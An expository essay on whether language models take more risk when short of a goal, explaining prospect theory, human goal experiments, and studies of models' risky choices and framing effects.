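# Do language models take more risk when they fall short of a goal?

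## Goals as reference points, and how language models are tested on them

Goal-induced risk taking is the tendency of people with a specific target to gamble when the safe choice would leave them short of it. A sales representative who is two orders below quota on the last day of the month may neglect a small, reliable customer to chase a large, doubtful one. Psychologists usually explain this with prospect theory, a theory of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In that theory, people judge an outcome by how far it falls above or below a reference point, counting it as a gain or a loss. If the reference point is a goal, any outcome below the goal counts as a loss, and people are more willing to take risks to avoid a loss than to increase a gain.

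Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. People now use them to make or recommend decisions, often with a target in the instructions, and researchers disagree about what the models do when a safe option would miss that target. One view is that they have learned from human writing the human tendency to take more risk when short of a goal. Another is that newer models calculate the average payoff of each option and choose the higher one. A third is that the behavior comes from the prompt, the text that sets the task, because a model told to reach a number will choose whatever option reaches it. All three views use findings about people as the basis for comparison, and those findings are explained by the shape of a curve relating outcomes to how much people value them.

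### The value function

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, not by the total they end up with, as economists had long assumed. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, gives the example of two people who both end up with $30,000. Under the older assumption, they would be equally content. But if one had expected $20,000 and the other $40,000, and those expectations are their reference points, the first has gained $10,000 and the second has lost $10,000.

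Tversky and Kahneman gave the theory its standard numbers in 1992, as medians from the choices of 25 graduate students. With x as the distance from the reference point, the value v of an outcome is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent 0.88 bends the curve. Because it is below 1, doubling a gain from $50 to $100 multiplies its value by about 1.84 rather than 2, and the same holds for losses. Each further dollar matters less the farther it lies from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. If the exponent were exactly 1, each half of the curve would be a straight line.

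The bend in the curve makes people cautious about gains. Suppose someone can take $50 for sure or a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Both options have an expected value of $50, which is the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability. The sure $50 has a value of 31.3, while the coin toss has half the value of $100, which is 28.8. A person with this curve therefore takes the sure amount. Someone who prefers a sure amount to a gamble of equal expected value is risk averse, someone who prefers the gamble is risk seeking, and someone indifferent between the two is risk neutral. The preference reverses for losses. A sure loss of $50 has a value of −70.4, while a coin toss between losing $100 and losing nothing has a value of −64.7. The second $50 of loss hurts less than the first, so the person risks it for a chance of losing nothing.

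The factor 2.25 expresses loss aversion, the greater weight of a loss than of a gain of the same size. Researchers write it as lambda, and a lambda of 1 means no loss aversion. With these numbers, a person would refuse a coin toss to win or lose $100, and would accept it only if the possible win were about $251 or more. Lambda does not affect the choice between two losses in the previous paragraph, because it multiplies both options equally. The preference for the gamble there comes entirely from the exponent, which discussions of "loss-averse" risk taking often do not make clear.

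*Prospect Theory in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, 2001) describes a fourfold pattern as prospect theory's most distinctive prediction: people avoid risk when gains are likely or losses are unlikely, and seek it when losses are likely or gains are unlikely. Familiar examples with unlikely outcomes are buying insurance, which avoids risk, and buying lottery tickets, which seeks it. The value function alone would not predict these choices, since it favours a sure $5 over a 5% chance of $100. Prospect theory adds that people give small probabilities too much weight, and anyone who treats that 5% as more than about 7% will prefer the gamble. An experiment that offers only long shots can therefore find the opposite of what the value function alone would predict, whether it tests people or models.

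### A goal in place of the status quo

None of this determines where the reference point lies. Researchers usually assume it is the status quo, which is reasonable enough in a laboratory, where the experimenter gives people money and offers them bets on it. Outside the laboratory, the assumption can seem odd. Collins asks whether the owner of a bicycle shop feels every sale as the loss of a bicycle. The reference point could also be what a person has recently been used to, what they expect, or what they are aiming for.

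In *Goals as Reference Points*, Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) argued for the last of these. In their account, people show loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity for results around a goal, just as they do for money around the status quo. In one of their vignettes, Sally and Trish both usually do 25 sit-ups. Sally sets herself a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39. Each does 35, is very tired, and stops. Both have beaten their usual number by ten, so they should feel the same if the status quo is their reference point. Measured against their goals, though, Sally is four ahead and Trish is four behind. The 1992 formula would give Sally's result a value of about 3.4 and Trish's −7.6.

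Moving the reference point can also reverse a choice between the same two options. Suppose someone can take a sure $80 or toss a coin for $60 or $100. Measured from zero, all of these are gains, and the formula slightly favours the sure amount, which has a value of 47.3 against 47.1 for the toss. Now suppose the person has a goal of $100. The $80 becomes a shortfall (the distance between the result and the goal) of $20, with a value of −31.4. The toss becomes an even chance of falling $40 short or reaching the goal, with a value of −28.9. The formula now favours the toss, although no payoff has changed. A much simpler rule, target attainment, would also favour the toss, because under it a person picks the option most likely to reach the goal and ignores the size of a miss.

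Heath and colleagues also used the curve to reinterpret older findings on effort and persistence. On their account, an extra unit of progress is worth little far below a goal and a lot close to it. *Savings subgoals and reference points* gives the example of a person who wants $3,000 for a used car and saves $25 by giving up lattes for a week. On the 1992 formula, that saving removes about 19 units of negative value when measured against the full $3,000, and about 31 when measured against a weekly subgoal of $60. The $25 seems to count for more when the target is near, so breaking up a large goal might motivate people. The same passage cites van Osch, van den Hout and Stiggelbout (2006) for further experimental support for goals as reference points.

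People usually have more than one goal, which complicates the theory. *Multiple Goals as Reference Points* reports four studies of how people feel about progress on two goals at once, one academic and one in fitness. Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity held for each goal separately, but succeeding at one goal and failing at the other felt worse than the sum of the two feelings would imply. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Higgins, Kanze and colleagues conclude from a literature review that people may use more than one reference point at once, and that the status quo is not always a neutral one. For example, a person who has $60 and a target of $100 may also compare the $60 with having nothing.

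### From feelings to gambles

The sit-ups vignette is about emotion. In *Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making*, Larrick, Heath and Wu (2009) tested whether people who would feel a shortfall as a loss will also gamble to avoid it. In three experiments, using negotiations and choices between gambles, they told some participants only to do their best and gave others a specific, challenging goal. Researchers call a goal that comes from someone else an assigned goal, whereas Sally's and Trish's goals were self-set.

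The participants with a goal took more risk. According to the summary in *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2013), people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles and strategies than people with vaguer or easier ones. In the negotiations, they took this risk by making larger demands. A larger demand brings more if the other side accepts it, but the other side is more likely to refuse. People with goals demanded so much that they destroyed value the parties could have shared. In earlier studies, Neale and Bazerman (1985) and Galinsky, Mussweiler and Medvec (2002) found that negotiators with goals were more likely to end in an impasse that left both sides worse off.

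"Do your best" is a sensible control because it encourages effort without setting a numerical target. The comparison is good evidence that adding a hard target raises risk taking, but weaker evidence about why. The value function predicts more gambling when a safe option falls short of the goal, and so does simply trying to reach the target. Telling these explanations apart requires varying how far short the options fall and how likely each is to reach the goal.

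Ordóñez and colleagues also describe real disasters. In 1976 the chairman of Continental Illinois Bank announced that within five years its lending would match that of any other bank. The bank moved from conservative corporate finance to aggressively seeking borrowers, bought risky loans from smaller banks, and needed a government rescue after massive defaults. The story is consistent with the idea that ambitious goals encourage risk-taking, but *Goals Gone Wild* argues against the overuse of goals, and Ordóñez and colleagues picked such cases knowing how they had ended, while banks without ambitious lending targets have also failed.

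Two of their other examples are more useful because they show behaviour on both sides of a goal. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) studied New York taxi drivers, most of whom aimed each day to earn twice the cab's rental fee. On rainy days, when fares came quickly, drivers reached that goal early and went home, giving up the best-paid hours of the week. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) found that people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport their performance, especially when they had fallen just short. Besides gambling, people who fall short of a goal can work harder or lie about the result.

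Marathon running offers a cleaner setting, since runners commonly aim for a finishing time and the clock shows whether they made it. In *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*, Markle, Wu and colleagues (2018) examined how satisfaction varied with the gap between a runner's goal and actual time. They found loss aversion, meaning that missing a goal reduced satisfaction more than beating it by the same margin increased it. They also found diminishing sensitivity and a jump in satisfaction at the goal itself, which the value function does not include. The 1992 curve is steeper below the reference point but passes through zero without a break, so a runner who misses the goal by one second should be only slightly less happy than one who exactly makes it. The jump means that reaching the goal brings extra satisfaction, which gives a person just below a goal a reason to gamble that is separate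 from the bend in the curve.

### How strong is human loss aversion?

The evidence for the figure of 2.25 is weaker than its use as a textbook constant suggests. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have produced average values of lambda from 1.96 down to 1.07. At 1.96, a person needs a possible win of about $215 to accept an even chance of losing $100, while at 1.07 a possible win of $108 is enough, which is almost no loss aversion.

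Lambda is hard to estimate partly because nobody can observe it directly. Suppose a person starts accepting a coin toss with a $100 loss once the possible win reaches $200. If value is a straight line on each side of zero, lambda is 2. If value is instead a curve with an exponent of 0.88 on each side, the same behaviour gives 1.84. Estimates also depend on which gambles an experimenter offers and which studies an analyst includes.

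The choice of reference point matters as well. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) describes experiments in which people rated, from −5 to 5, how they would feel about an expected outcome, a better one and an equally distant worse one. The expected outcome was either pleasant or unpleasant, such as an exam grade of B or D, an exercise goal of 27 sit-ups or 7, or headphones at $120 or $310. People were loss averse when the expected outcome was pleasant, but when it was unpleasant, the improvement changed their feelings more than the deterioration did, which Mellers and Yin call gain seeking. If that is right, there may be no single human lambda, and demanding and undemanding goals may affect people differently.

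Strong loss aversion can make someone who is below a goal less willing to gamble. Suppose the person with a sure $80 and a goal of $100 is offered a coin toss for $40 or $120. The toss can now end above the goal, so lambda affects the choice by giving shortfalls more weight than the surplus. With the exponent still at 0.88 and the probabilities taken at face value, the person accepts the toss if lambda is below about 1.6 and refuses it if lambda is higher. So a finding that a language model is less loss averse than people would not show that it gambles less below a target. For bets like this one, it would suggest that the model gambles more.

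### Putting the choice to a language model

In the simplest choice experiment on a language model, the researcher writes a prompt that describes two options, for instance $80 for certain or an even chance of $60 or $100, asks the model to pick one, and records its answer.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary, and near zero the model almost always gives its most likely answer. Researchers therefore send the same prompt many times, usually in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and record how often the model picks the gamble. If the developer gives access to the probabilities, researchers can read those of the two answers directly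 instead of repeating the prompt.

Running the same prompt 100 times on one model is not equivalent to testing 100 participants. If the model gambles in 60 of those runs, the sampling error is about five percentage points, but this covers only the model's randomness on that exact wording. Rewording the choice may shift the result by far more, so researchers usually learn more from varying the amounts, probabilities and story than from another thousand runs of a single prompt.

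Varying the order of the options matters because some models favour whichever option comes first or is labelled A. A model that picks option A 80% of the time, whatever it contains, will look strongly risk seeking if the gamble is always option A. Swapping the options in half of the runs brings its rate of choosing the gamble down to 50%, which correctly indicates that it has no preference about risk.

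The form of the answer also matters. A researcher can require a single letter immediately or ask the model to write out its reasoning before it chooses. A model that writes first can multiply the payoffs by their probabilities, and if it writes that both options average $80, it then chooses with that sentence as part of its input. Developers tune conversational models to answer directly in dialogue, and they give reasoning models further training to work through a problem before answering. But a conversational model will also reason at length if prompted to, so the type of model and the form of the answer can vary separately. An experiment that compares a conversational model answering in one letter with a reasoning model writing several pages changes both at once.

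Kahneman and Tversky's questions are among the most reprinted in psychology, so a model's training text very probably includes both the questions and the usual human answers. This contamination can make recall look like preference. New amounts and unfamiliar stories reduce the problem but do not remove it. Some researchers test this influence directly by placing papers on loss aversion in the prompt and checking whether the model's choices change.

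Contamination is a particular problem for the evidence on feelings. A good model will answer that Sally is happier than Trish, which shows that it has learned how people react to missed goals. The answer is weak evidence of what the model itself would choose if it had a target of $100 and was offered a safe $80. The experiments of Larrick, Heath and Wu measure choices, so they are a better template for testing models than the sit-ups vignette.

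A version of the original human goal experiments for language models would be inexpensive to run. The options would stay the same, while one prompt asks the model to earn as much as it can and another gives it a target that the safe option cannot reach. A third prompt might mention the same number without making it a goal, to check whether the number alone affects the choice. To study self-set goals, the researcher would first ask the model to name its own target. No published study appears to have repeated the human experiments on language models in this way. Most work on models concerns the framing effect, a change in choice when the same outcomes are worded as gains or as losses. This evidence is related because both methods try to move the reference point without changing the payoffs. But an assigned goal, unlike gain or loss wording, also indicates what the person who wrote the prompt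 wants, so a model that gambles to reach it may just be following instructions.

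## Why an agent below a target might gamble

A person or language model that gambles when below a target may be following the value function, with the target as the reference point, or picking the option most likely to reach the target. The agent may also gamble because the gamble has a higher average payoff, regardless of the target. Telling these explanations apart requires situations in which they predict different choices.

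### Three rules for the same choice

Suppose someone can choose between a sure 50 and a 50% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise. Both options have an expected value of 50, so a person who goes by expected value is indifferent. Setting a goal doesn't change this, because it doesn't affect either expected value.

The value function gives a different answer once it has the goal at its centre, as Heath and colleagues proposed. With no goal, it favours the sure 50, as in the earlier example (31.3 against 28.8). With a goal of 100, the options become a sure shortfall of 50 and an even chance of a shortfall of 100 or none, and the gamble scores higher, at −64.7 against −70.4. (These figures take the probabilities at face value, as do all the scores below.)

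An agent trying to reach a target of 100 would also gamble, because the sure 50 falls short. Adding a goal of 100 to this choice therefore cannot distinguish target attainment from the value function as the reason for gambling, even if the goal has a large effect.

A model that compares expected values might also take the gamble, because it could use the goal to break a tie between two equal averages. Lowering the chance of winning to 48% reduces the gamble's average to 48, so a model that puts expected value first should take the sure 50, while the other two rules still favour the gamble.

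| Options | Goal | Expected value | Value function | Target attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 50, or 50% chance of 100 | None | Indifferent | Sure 50 | No prediction |
| Sure 50, or 50% chance of 100 | 100 | Indifferent | Gamble | Gamble |
| Sure 50, or 48% chance of 100 | 100 | Sure 50 | Gamble | Gamble |
| Sure 50, or 50% chance of 100 | 150 | Indifferent | Gamble, narrowly | Indifferent |
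| Sure 95, or 10% chance of 100 | 100 | Sure 95 | Sure 95 | Gamble |

### Choices that separate the rules

An unreachable goal can separate target attainment from the value function. With a goal of 150, neither option can succeed, so target attainment gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The value function still gives the gamble a slightly higher score, because of diminishing sensitivity. The sure 50 falls 100 short and scores −129.5, while the gamble falls 50 short half the time and 150 short the other half, which averages −127.7.

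However, the margin is only 1.8, so a model that answers with some randomness might split its choices almost evenly even if it followed the curve. A goal of 110 is a better test because it is still out of reach but doubles the margin, with scores of −78.9 for the gamble and −82.6 for the sure amount.

In the other test, the goal is again 100, and the choice is between a sure 95 and a 10% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise. Target attainment favours the gamble, because the sure 95 has no chance of reaching the goal. The value function favours the 95, which scores −9.3, against −116.5 for the gamble. Giving too much weight to the small probability would not change this. If a person treated the 10% chance as 25%, the gamble would still score −97.1. Expected value also favours the 95, so this test can distinguish target attainment from the other two rules but cannot distinguish those two from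 each other.

A researcher could also keep the sure 50 and the goal of 100 and gradually lower the chance of winning. An agent that maximises expected value would stop gambling when the chance reached 50%. An agent that follows the value function would stop at about 46%, compared with 54% if it had no goal. An agent that cares only about reaching the target would gamble as long as it had any chance of winning. The standard value function therefore allows only a modest increase in risk taking, and it would not explain why a model gave up the sure 50 for a 20% chance of 100.

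### A jump at the goal

Real decision makers may combine these rules, caring both about how much they get and about whether they succeed. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, added the overall probability of success to the standard theory, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. They found that this is equivalent to giving the utility function a jump at the aspiration level, the result a person hopes to reach. In the extreme case, where only reaching the target matters, every result below it is worth 0 and every other result is worth 1, so an option's average utility equals its chance of success.

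In *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) worked out how people behave when their utility function jumps at a threshold. They distinguish two attitudes to risk. Failure avoidance is a willingness to take risks for even a tiny success when failure is likely enough, and success attachment is a willingness to take risks to avoid even a tiny failure. The kinked curve of prospect theory produces only failure avoidance. They proved that the two attitudes can occur together only if the utility function jumps at the threshold. They also found that a sharper kink makes a person more loss averse but less prone to failure avoidance, which fits the earlier point that strong loss aversion can discourage gambling below a goal.

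The near-miss test above would detect only a very large extra penalty for missing the goal. The long shot beats the sure 95 only if that penalty is more than 1,070 on the scale of the value function, where a shortfall of 100 lowers value by about 129. Smaller stakes make the test more sensitive. With a choice between a sure 99 and a gamble that pays 100 with a 10% chance and 98 otherwise, a penalty of about 15 is enough to favor the gamble. A model that took the 99 here would show little sign of giving extra weight to reaching the goal. One that gambled here but refused the long shot against 95 would seem to give weight to both reaching the goal and the amounts.

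The evidence that people's satisfaction jumps when they reach a target is mixed. Marathon runners report extra satisfaction on reaching their goal time. Researchers have often assumed a similar aspiration level at zero, the line between winning and losing money, but *No aspiration to win?* (Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven, 2015) found no support for this in two experiments. Nobody had set zero as a target, so the result does not count against a jump at an assigned goal.

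Koop and Johnson (2012), in *The use of multiple reference points in risky decision making*, found stronger signs of target attainment. Their participants could use a minimum requirement, the status quo and a goal within a single decision. Most often they maximised their chance of reaching these points, even when this meant more risk, a lower expected value or a choice that prospect theory did not predict. A language model that chose this way could therefore resemble people without following prospect theory's value function.

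Different parts of the value function may also have different reference points. *Expectations and Aspirations* (Golman and Loewenstein, 2012) proposes a model in which loss aversion applies to results below the status quo or what a person expects, while diminishing sensitivity depends on the distance from the aspiration. Someone who starts with nothing and has a goal of 100 would not feel a result of 50 as a loss, but would still have a reason to gamble for more. In the earlier choice between a sure 80 and a coin toss for 40 or 120, loss aversion around the goal can make a person refuse the toss, but loss aversion around zero cannot, since every result is above zero.

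### When the target is the task

An agent's instructions can make reaching the target the only thing that matters. Suppose a prompt tells a model that it must finish with at least 100. Read literally, this means that finishing with 95 is as much a failure as finishing with 50, so the model should choose the option most likely to reach 100. It should then take a 10% chance of reaching 100 over a certain 95, and it could do so without having a human-like attitude to losses.

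Asking for as many points as possible, and adding that 100 would be a good result, sets a different task, in which giving up the 95 would be a mistake. Many instructions fall somewhere between these two tasks. For example, "Your goal is to earn 100" leaves unclear how much 95 is worth, and a model that gambles may have read the goal as pass or fail. The same ambiguity arises when researchers give a model a target in a gambling game. They could reduce it by stating the payoff, using one prompt that rewards only reaching 100 and another that rewards every point but still names 100 as the goal. If a model gambled at a lower expected value under the second prompt, that would be better evidence that the goal itself distorts the choice.

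Biologists have studied a natural version of the pass-or-fail task. Small birds in winter must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night, and a bird that falls slightly short can starve just like one that falls far short. *Clarifying the relationship between prospect theory and risk-sensitive foraging theory* (Houston, Fawcett and colleagues, 2014) describes a rule that Stephens derived in 1981 for a bird with two food sources of equal average yield. The bird should use the more variable source if its reserves plus its expected gains are less than it needs, and the steadier source if they are more. For example, a bird with 10 units of energy, an average gain of 2 units an hour and four hours of daylight left can expect to end the day with 18. It should gamble on the variable source if it needs 20 and use the steadier one if it needs 16. Experiments on animals have given mixed support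 to this rule.

The bird's switch from caution to risk looks like prospect theory, and some researchers have argued that evolution explains the human pattern this way. Houston and colleagues disagree. Prospect theory concerns changes from a reference point, whereas survival depends on the reserves a bird has at dusk, however it arrived at them. Stephens's model also implies the opposite of loss aversion, since a bird at the critical level gains more from a rise in reserves than it loses from an equal fall. The simple rule also assumes that extra reserves have no value. If they help the bird survive the next day, the best choice changes. A language model that takes more risk below a threshold and less above it could likewise be maximising its chance of success, without anything resembling the human value function.

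### People with a minimum to reach

In *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, Jarecki and Rieskamp gave 59 people a pass-or-fail task of this kind. In each round, participants chose five times between the same two gambles, one riskier than the other, and tried to reach a points goal. The researchers drew five rounds at random and paid a bonus for those in which the participant had reached the goal. One of the harder goals was 33 points. The safer gamble gave 7 points with a 70% chance and 3 otherwise, while the riskier one gave 9 with a 60% chance and 1 otherwise. Both averaged 5.8 points, or 29 over five choices, so someone with average luck would miss the goal by four points.

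Finding the best strategy for such a task requires planning backwards from the last choice. Jarecki and Rieskamp illustrate this with a goal of 14 points and two choices. The risky gamble pays 10 points with a 60% chance and 1 otherwise, and the safe one pays 7 with an 80% chance and 4 otherwise. Both average 6.4 points. After the first choice, a person with 10 points is sure to succeed by playing safe. With 7 points, playing safe gives an 80% chance of success. With 4 points, only the risky gamble can succeed, with a 60% chance. With 1 point, neither gamble can reach the goal.

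Starting with the safe gamble therefore gives a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 76%, chance of success, while starting with the risky one gives 60%. The best player starts with the safe gamble and switches to the risky one only after a poor first result. The player could calculate this plan in advance, though an observer who saw only the second choice might mistake it for a reaction to disappointment.

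People came fairly close to this standard. In the five-choice rounds, when one option was better, they picked it 75% of the time. Jarecki and Rieskamp report that someone who simply maximised value would have picked it 70% of the time, so the 75% does not show much skill at planning for a goal.

The share of risky choices rose from 17% with a goal of 24 to 75% with a goal of 40, but the risky option also went from having a much lower expected value than the safe one to having a higher one. A regression that took expected value into account is better evidence, and it showed that participants still chose the risky option more often when it gave them a larger advantage in reaching the goal.

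Jarecki and Rieskamp then tested a version of prospect theory with a moving reference point. With g as the goal, s as the points collected so far and n as the number of choices left, the reference point r is:

r = (g − s) / n

The reference point is the average number of points a participant still needs from each choice. With a goal of 33 and five choices left, it is 6.6, so a result of 7 counts as a small gain and a result of 3 as a loss. If the participant collects only 6 points in the first two choices, the reference point rises to 9. The best result of the risky gamble then only matches the reference point, and every other result is a loss.

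This model best predicted the choices of 37 participants (63%) in a separate set of single choices. The optimal strategy with some randomness added was best for 11, and random choice was best for another 11. For these choices, participants imagined themselves partway through a round and received no payment or feedback. They chose optimally only 56% of the time. In the paid rounds, the optimal model fitted slightly better on average. People may have relied more on a simple comparison with the goal when they faced a situation without having made the earlier choices in the round, which is also how researchers usually present choices to language models.

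Marbacher, Jarecki and Rieskamp (2021) found stronger support for the moving reference point in a follow-up, *How Goals Erase Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making*, which tested 100 people with pairs of gambles that had equal expected values. The model with the moving reference point best described 87 of them, and the optimal strategy best described only two. One participant needed 22 points from five choices. If the later choices were optimal, starting with the risky gamble gave a 72% chance of success and starting with the safe one gave 70%, but the participant chose the safe gamble every time. Relative to the 4.4 points needed per choice, the risky gamble offered a gain of 3.6 or a loss of 2.4, and the safe one a gain of 0.6 or a loss of 1.4. Someone who gave losses more weight would put avoiding the larger possible loss ahead of a slightly better chance of success.

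Marbacher and colleagues also varied the wording. In some problems participants gained points towards a goal, and in others they lost points and had to stay above a minimum, with the same chances of success in both. Participants took the risky option in 48% to 49% of choices under every wording, so the usual framing effect did not appear. The study covered only two levels of difficulty, and framing might still matter when a goal is very easy. But the result weakens the case for using gain and loss wording as a substitute for goals when testing language models, because a model could respond strongly to a target even if the wording had no effect on it.

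### Running out of resources

An agent may also gamble because it has little left to lose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) analyses agents that maximise total reward over a fixed number of rounds but must stop if their budget reaches zero. An agent with a budget of b counts a reward of R as the larger of R and −b, because it cannot lose more than it has. Any further loss falls on someone else or is left out of the calculation.

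One of their examples is an AI assistant that tries to keep a user satisfied. Asking for more detail always adds 1 point of satisfaction. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 points and removes 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7. An extreme answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 points and removes 100 otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5, so the moderate answer is best on average. But if the user has only 10 points left and the assistant has one response left, it can lose at most 10. The averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so the assistant gives the extreme answer. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change this choice, because the assistant would still lose at most 10 points.

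The number of rounds left can reverse this effect. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that an agent with a large enough budget maximises expected reward. An agent with a small budget tends to play safe when many rounds remain, because it would lose all its future rewards if it ran out, and tends to gamble near the end. The agent has no preference for risk in any of these cases, and its behaviour changes because the consequences of losing change.

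They illustrate the last two cases with a choice of coins. A silver coin always pays $1, and a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. For a player with $1 and one round left, the golden coin gains $4.50 on average, because the player can lose only $1. With three rounds left, choosing gold first and playing well afterwards gives an expected final balance of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for choosing silver first. With ten rounds left, silver is the better first choice, because a player who went bankrupt would lose the income from the other nine rounds.

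Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models from 2024 and 2025, telling them to maximise expected returns. All five chose silver when the game had ten rounds. In the three-round game, the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold when the prompt allowed them plenty of time to calculate, while the conversational models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. The reasoning models also chose silver when told to answer quickly. The demonstration was informal, with a few printed answers, and a correct choice did not always come from a correct calculation. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro limited the possible loss to the budget in its calculation for the three-round game, but subtracted the full $10 for the ten-round game.

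None of these prompts set a target, yet the reasoning models took a gamble with a lower average payoff on paper. The same could happen in an experiment on goals if the model can go bankrupt, and a researcher might then mistake an effect of the bankruptcy rule for an effect of the goal. A researcher could test for this by letting the balance go below zero and counting the debt in the final score. This should stop gambling that came from the limit on losses, but not gambling to reach the target.

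## The case that models inherit human risk preferences from text

Much of the text language models are trained on describes people winning, losing and falling short. A newspaper reports that a football team sent its goalkeeper forward when it was a goal down in the last minute. A business memoir explains why a division behind on its quota staked the quarter's results on one big order. To predict such passages well, a model has to learn when people play safe and when they take chances. If a researcher then asks it to choose between a sure amount and a gamble, the most likely continuation may be what a person would choose.

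On this view, models learn the human pattern of risk-taking from text, without anyone programming it in or asking for it in the prompt. The same explanation covers falling short of a goal, because people write about missed targets as well as lost money.

One weakness in this argument is that people also write about how they ought to decide. A finance textbook that describes loss aversion, for example, usually warns against it. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, suggest that training text mostly presents such biases as mistakes and that models have learned to avoid them. A model trained on human text could therefore copy either what people do or what they recommend.

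Studies of early models matter mainly as the origin of the inheritance hypothesis, since those models are now obsolete. Binz and Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3 showed a framing effect on classic vignettes. Ross, Kim and Lo then asked in *LLM economicus?* (2024) how far the biases in training text carry over to models. Of the nine models they tried, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answered the gambling questions consistently enough to analyse. GPT-4 Turbo was risk seeking for losses, as people are, but GPT-4 was risk averse.

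More direct evidence on where biases come from requires changing how a model is trained. A model usually learns first to predict a very large body of text (pretraining), then from example instructions and answers (fine-tuning). In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. They scored the resulting models on 32 biases, including the framing effect and loss aversion. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

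This shows that the biases come mostly from pretraining, as the inheritance view requires, but not that they match human ones. One of the 32 biases was the certainty effect, people's extra liking for a sure outcome. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean the human direction, the original fine-tuned version of T5 scored 0.17 and that of OLMo scored −0.13, though both had learned from human text. The comparison also covers all the biases together, in small models, so framing or loss aversion alone might behave differently.

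### Seven stories with equal averages

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) makes the fullest case that models acquire human risk preferences as they learn language. Payne wrote new stories so that the models could not have read them before. Each story offers three options that average half a point: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points.

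Each story had a loss version and a gain version. In a story about a company merger, for example, the certain option either prevented a half-point decline in market share or added half a point. Another story was about a career change, and another was about the last two minutes of a championship game. The rest were about conflicts between states over islands, a border and a trade route. Payne also ran the border story in French.

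Payne tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and two reasoning models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking. Each model faced each version 25 times and explained its choice. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2, from safest to riskiest, then subtracted a model's average score in the gain version from its average in the loss version. A result of +2 would mean the model always chose the riskiest option in the loss version and always chose the safest in the gain version.

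| Story | Safest option, loss version | Safest option, gain version | Framing effect, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 8% | 89% | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | 25% | 68% | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | 24% | 55% | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute in French | 25% | 40% | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Trade route | 88% | 82% | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Business merger | 66% | 62% | −0.24 to +0.12 |
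| Career change | 87% | 42% | −0.60 to −0.37 |

The championship story had a very large effect in the same direction as in humans, and the military stories had a moderate one. In the merger and trade stories, the wording made little difference for most models. The career story reversed the pattern in all five models, which played safe when their industry was in decline and took more risk when they had a chance to advance. Payne writes in the abstract that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but the largest effect by far was in the championship story, which is civilian.

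Payne concludes from this unevenness that the models learned how people talk about sport, war and careers, and that an attitude to risk came with each way of talking. If they had only memorised the rule that people gamble more when they are losing, Payne argues, they should have applied it in every story. Human framing effects also depend on the setting. Payne cites Hermanns and Kokot (2023), who found that people in seven European countries were more risk averse in a health scenario than in an equivalent one about a bomb.

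But Payne did not give the stories to people, so it is unclear whether the models' pattern matches a human one. The reversal supports inheritance if people would also play safe in the losing version of the career story, and counts against it if they would gamble. Without that comparison, the theory is compatible with almost any result. The reversal also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that someone whose industry is laying people off has good reason to take a guaranteed job.

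The model o3 took more risk in the loss versions of the maritime and border stories, even though it calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of its answers to the military stories. In one answer, it noted that all three options averaged half a point, then chose to deploy forces because a negotiated settlement would reward the other state's incursion. Because the options had equal expected values, o3 had to choose on other grounds, so the result does not show that it would accept a lower expected value to avoid a loss. The two reasoning models were about as sensitive to the story version as the other models were, whereas *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found reasoning models largely insensitive to framing.

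### The coach who is 15 points behind

The championship story is the closest Payne comes to testing the effect of a goal, because the coach wants to win the title. But its two versions differ in more than wording; they describe different situations. In the gain version the game is tied, so a certain lead of half a point would win it if nothing else changed. The riskiest option gives a lead only 25% of the time. A coach who cared only about winning would take the certain lead, and the models did so in 89% of runs.

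In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and the options can at best stop the opponent from scoring two more. Taken literally, no option can win the game. The models still chose the riskiest one in 86% of runs. In one answer, GPT-4o explained that a bold move might spark a rally, but the stated payoffs include no such effect. It seems to have chosen the option that sounded most like an attempt to win.

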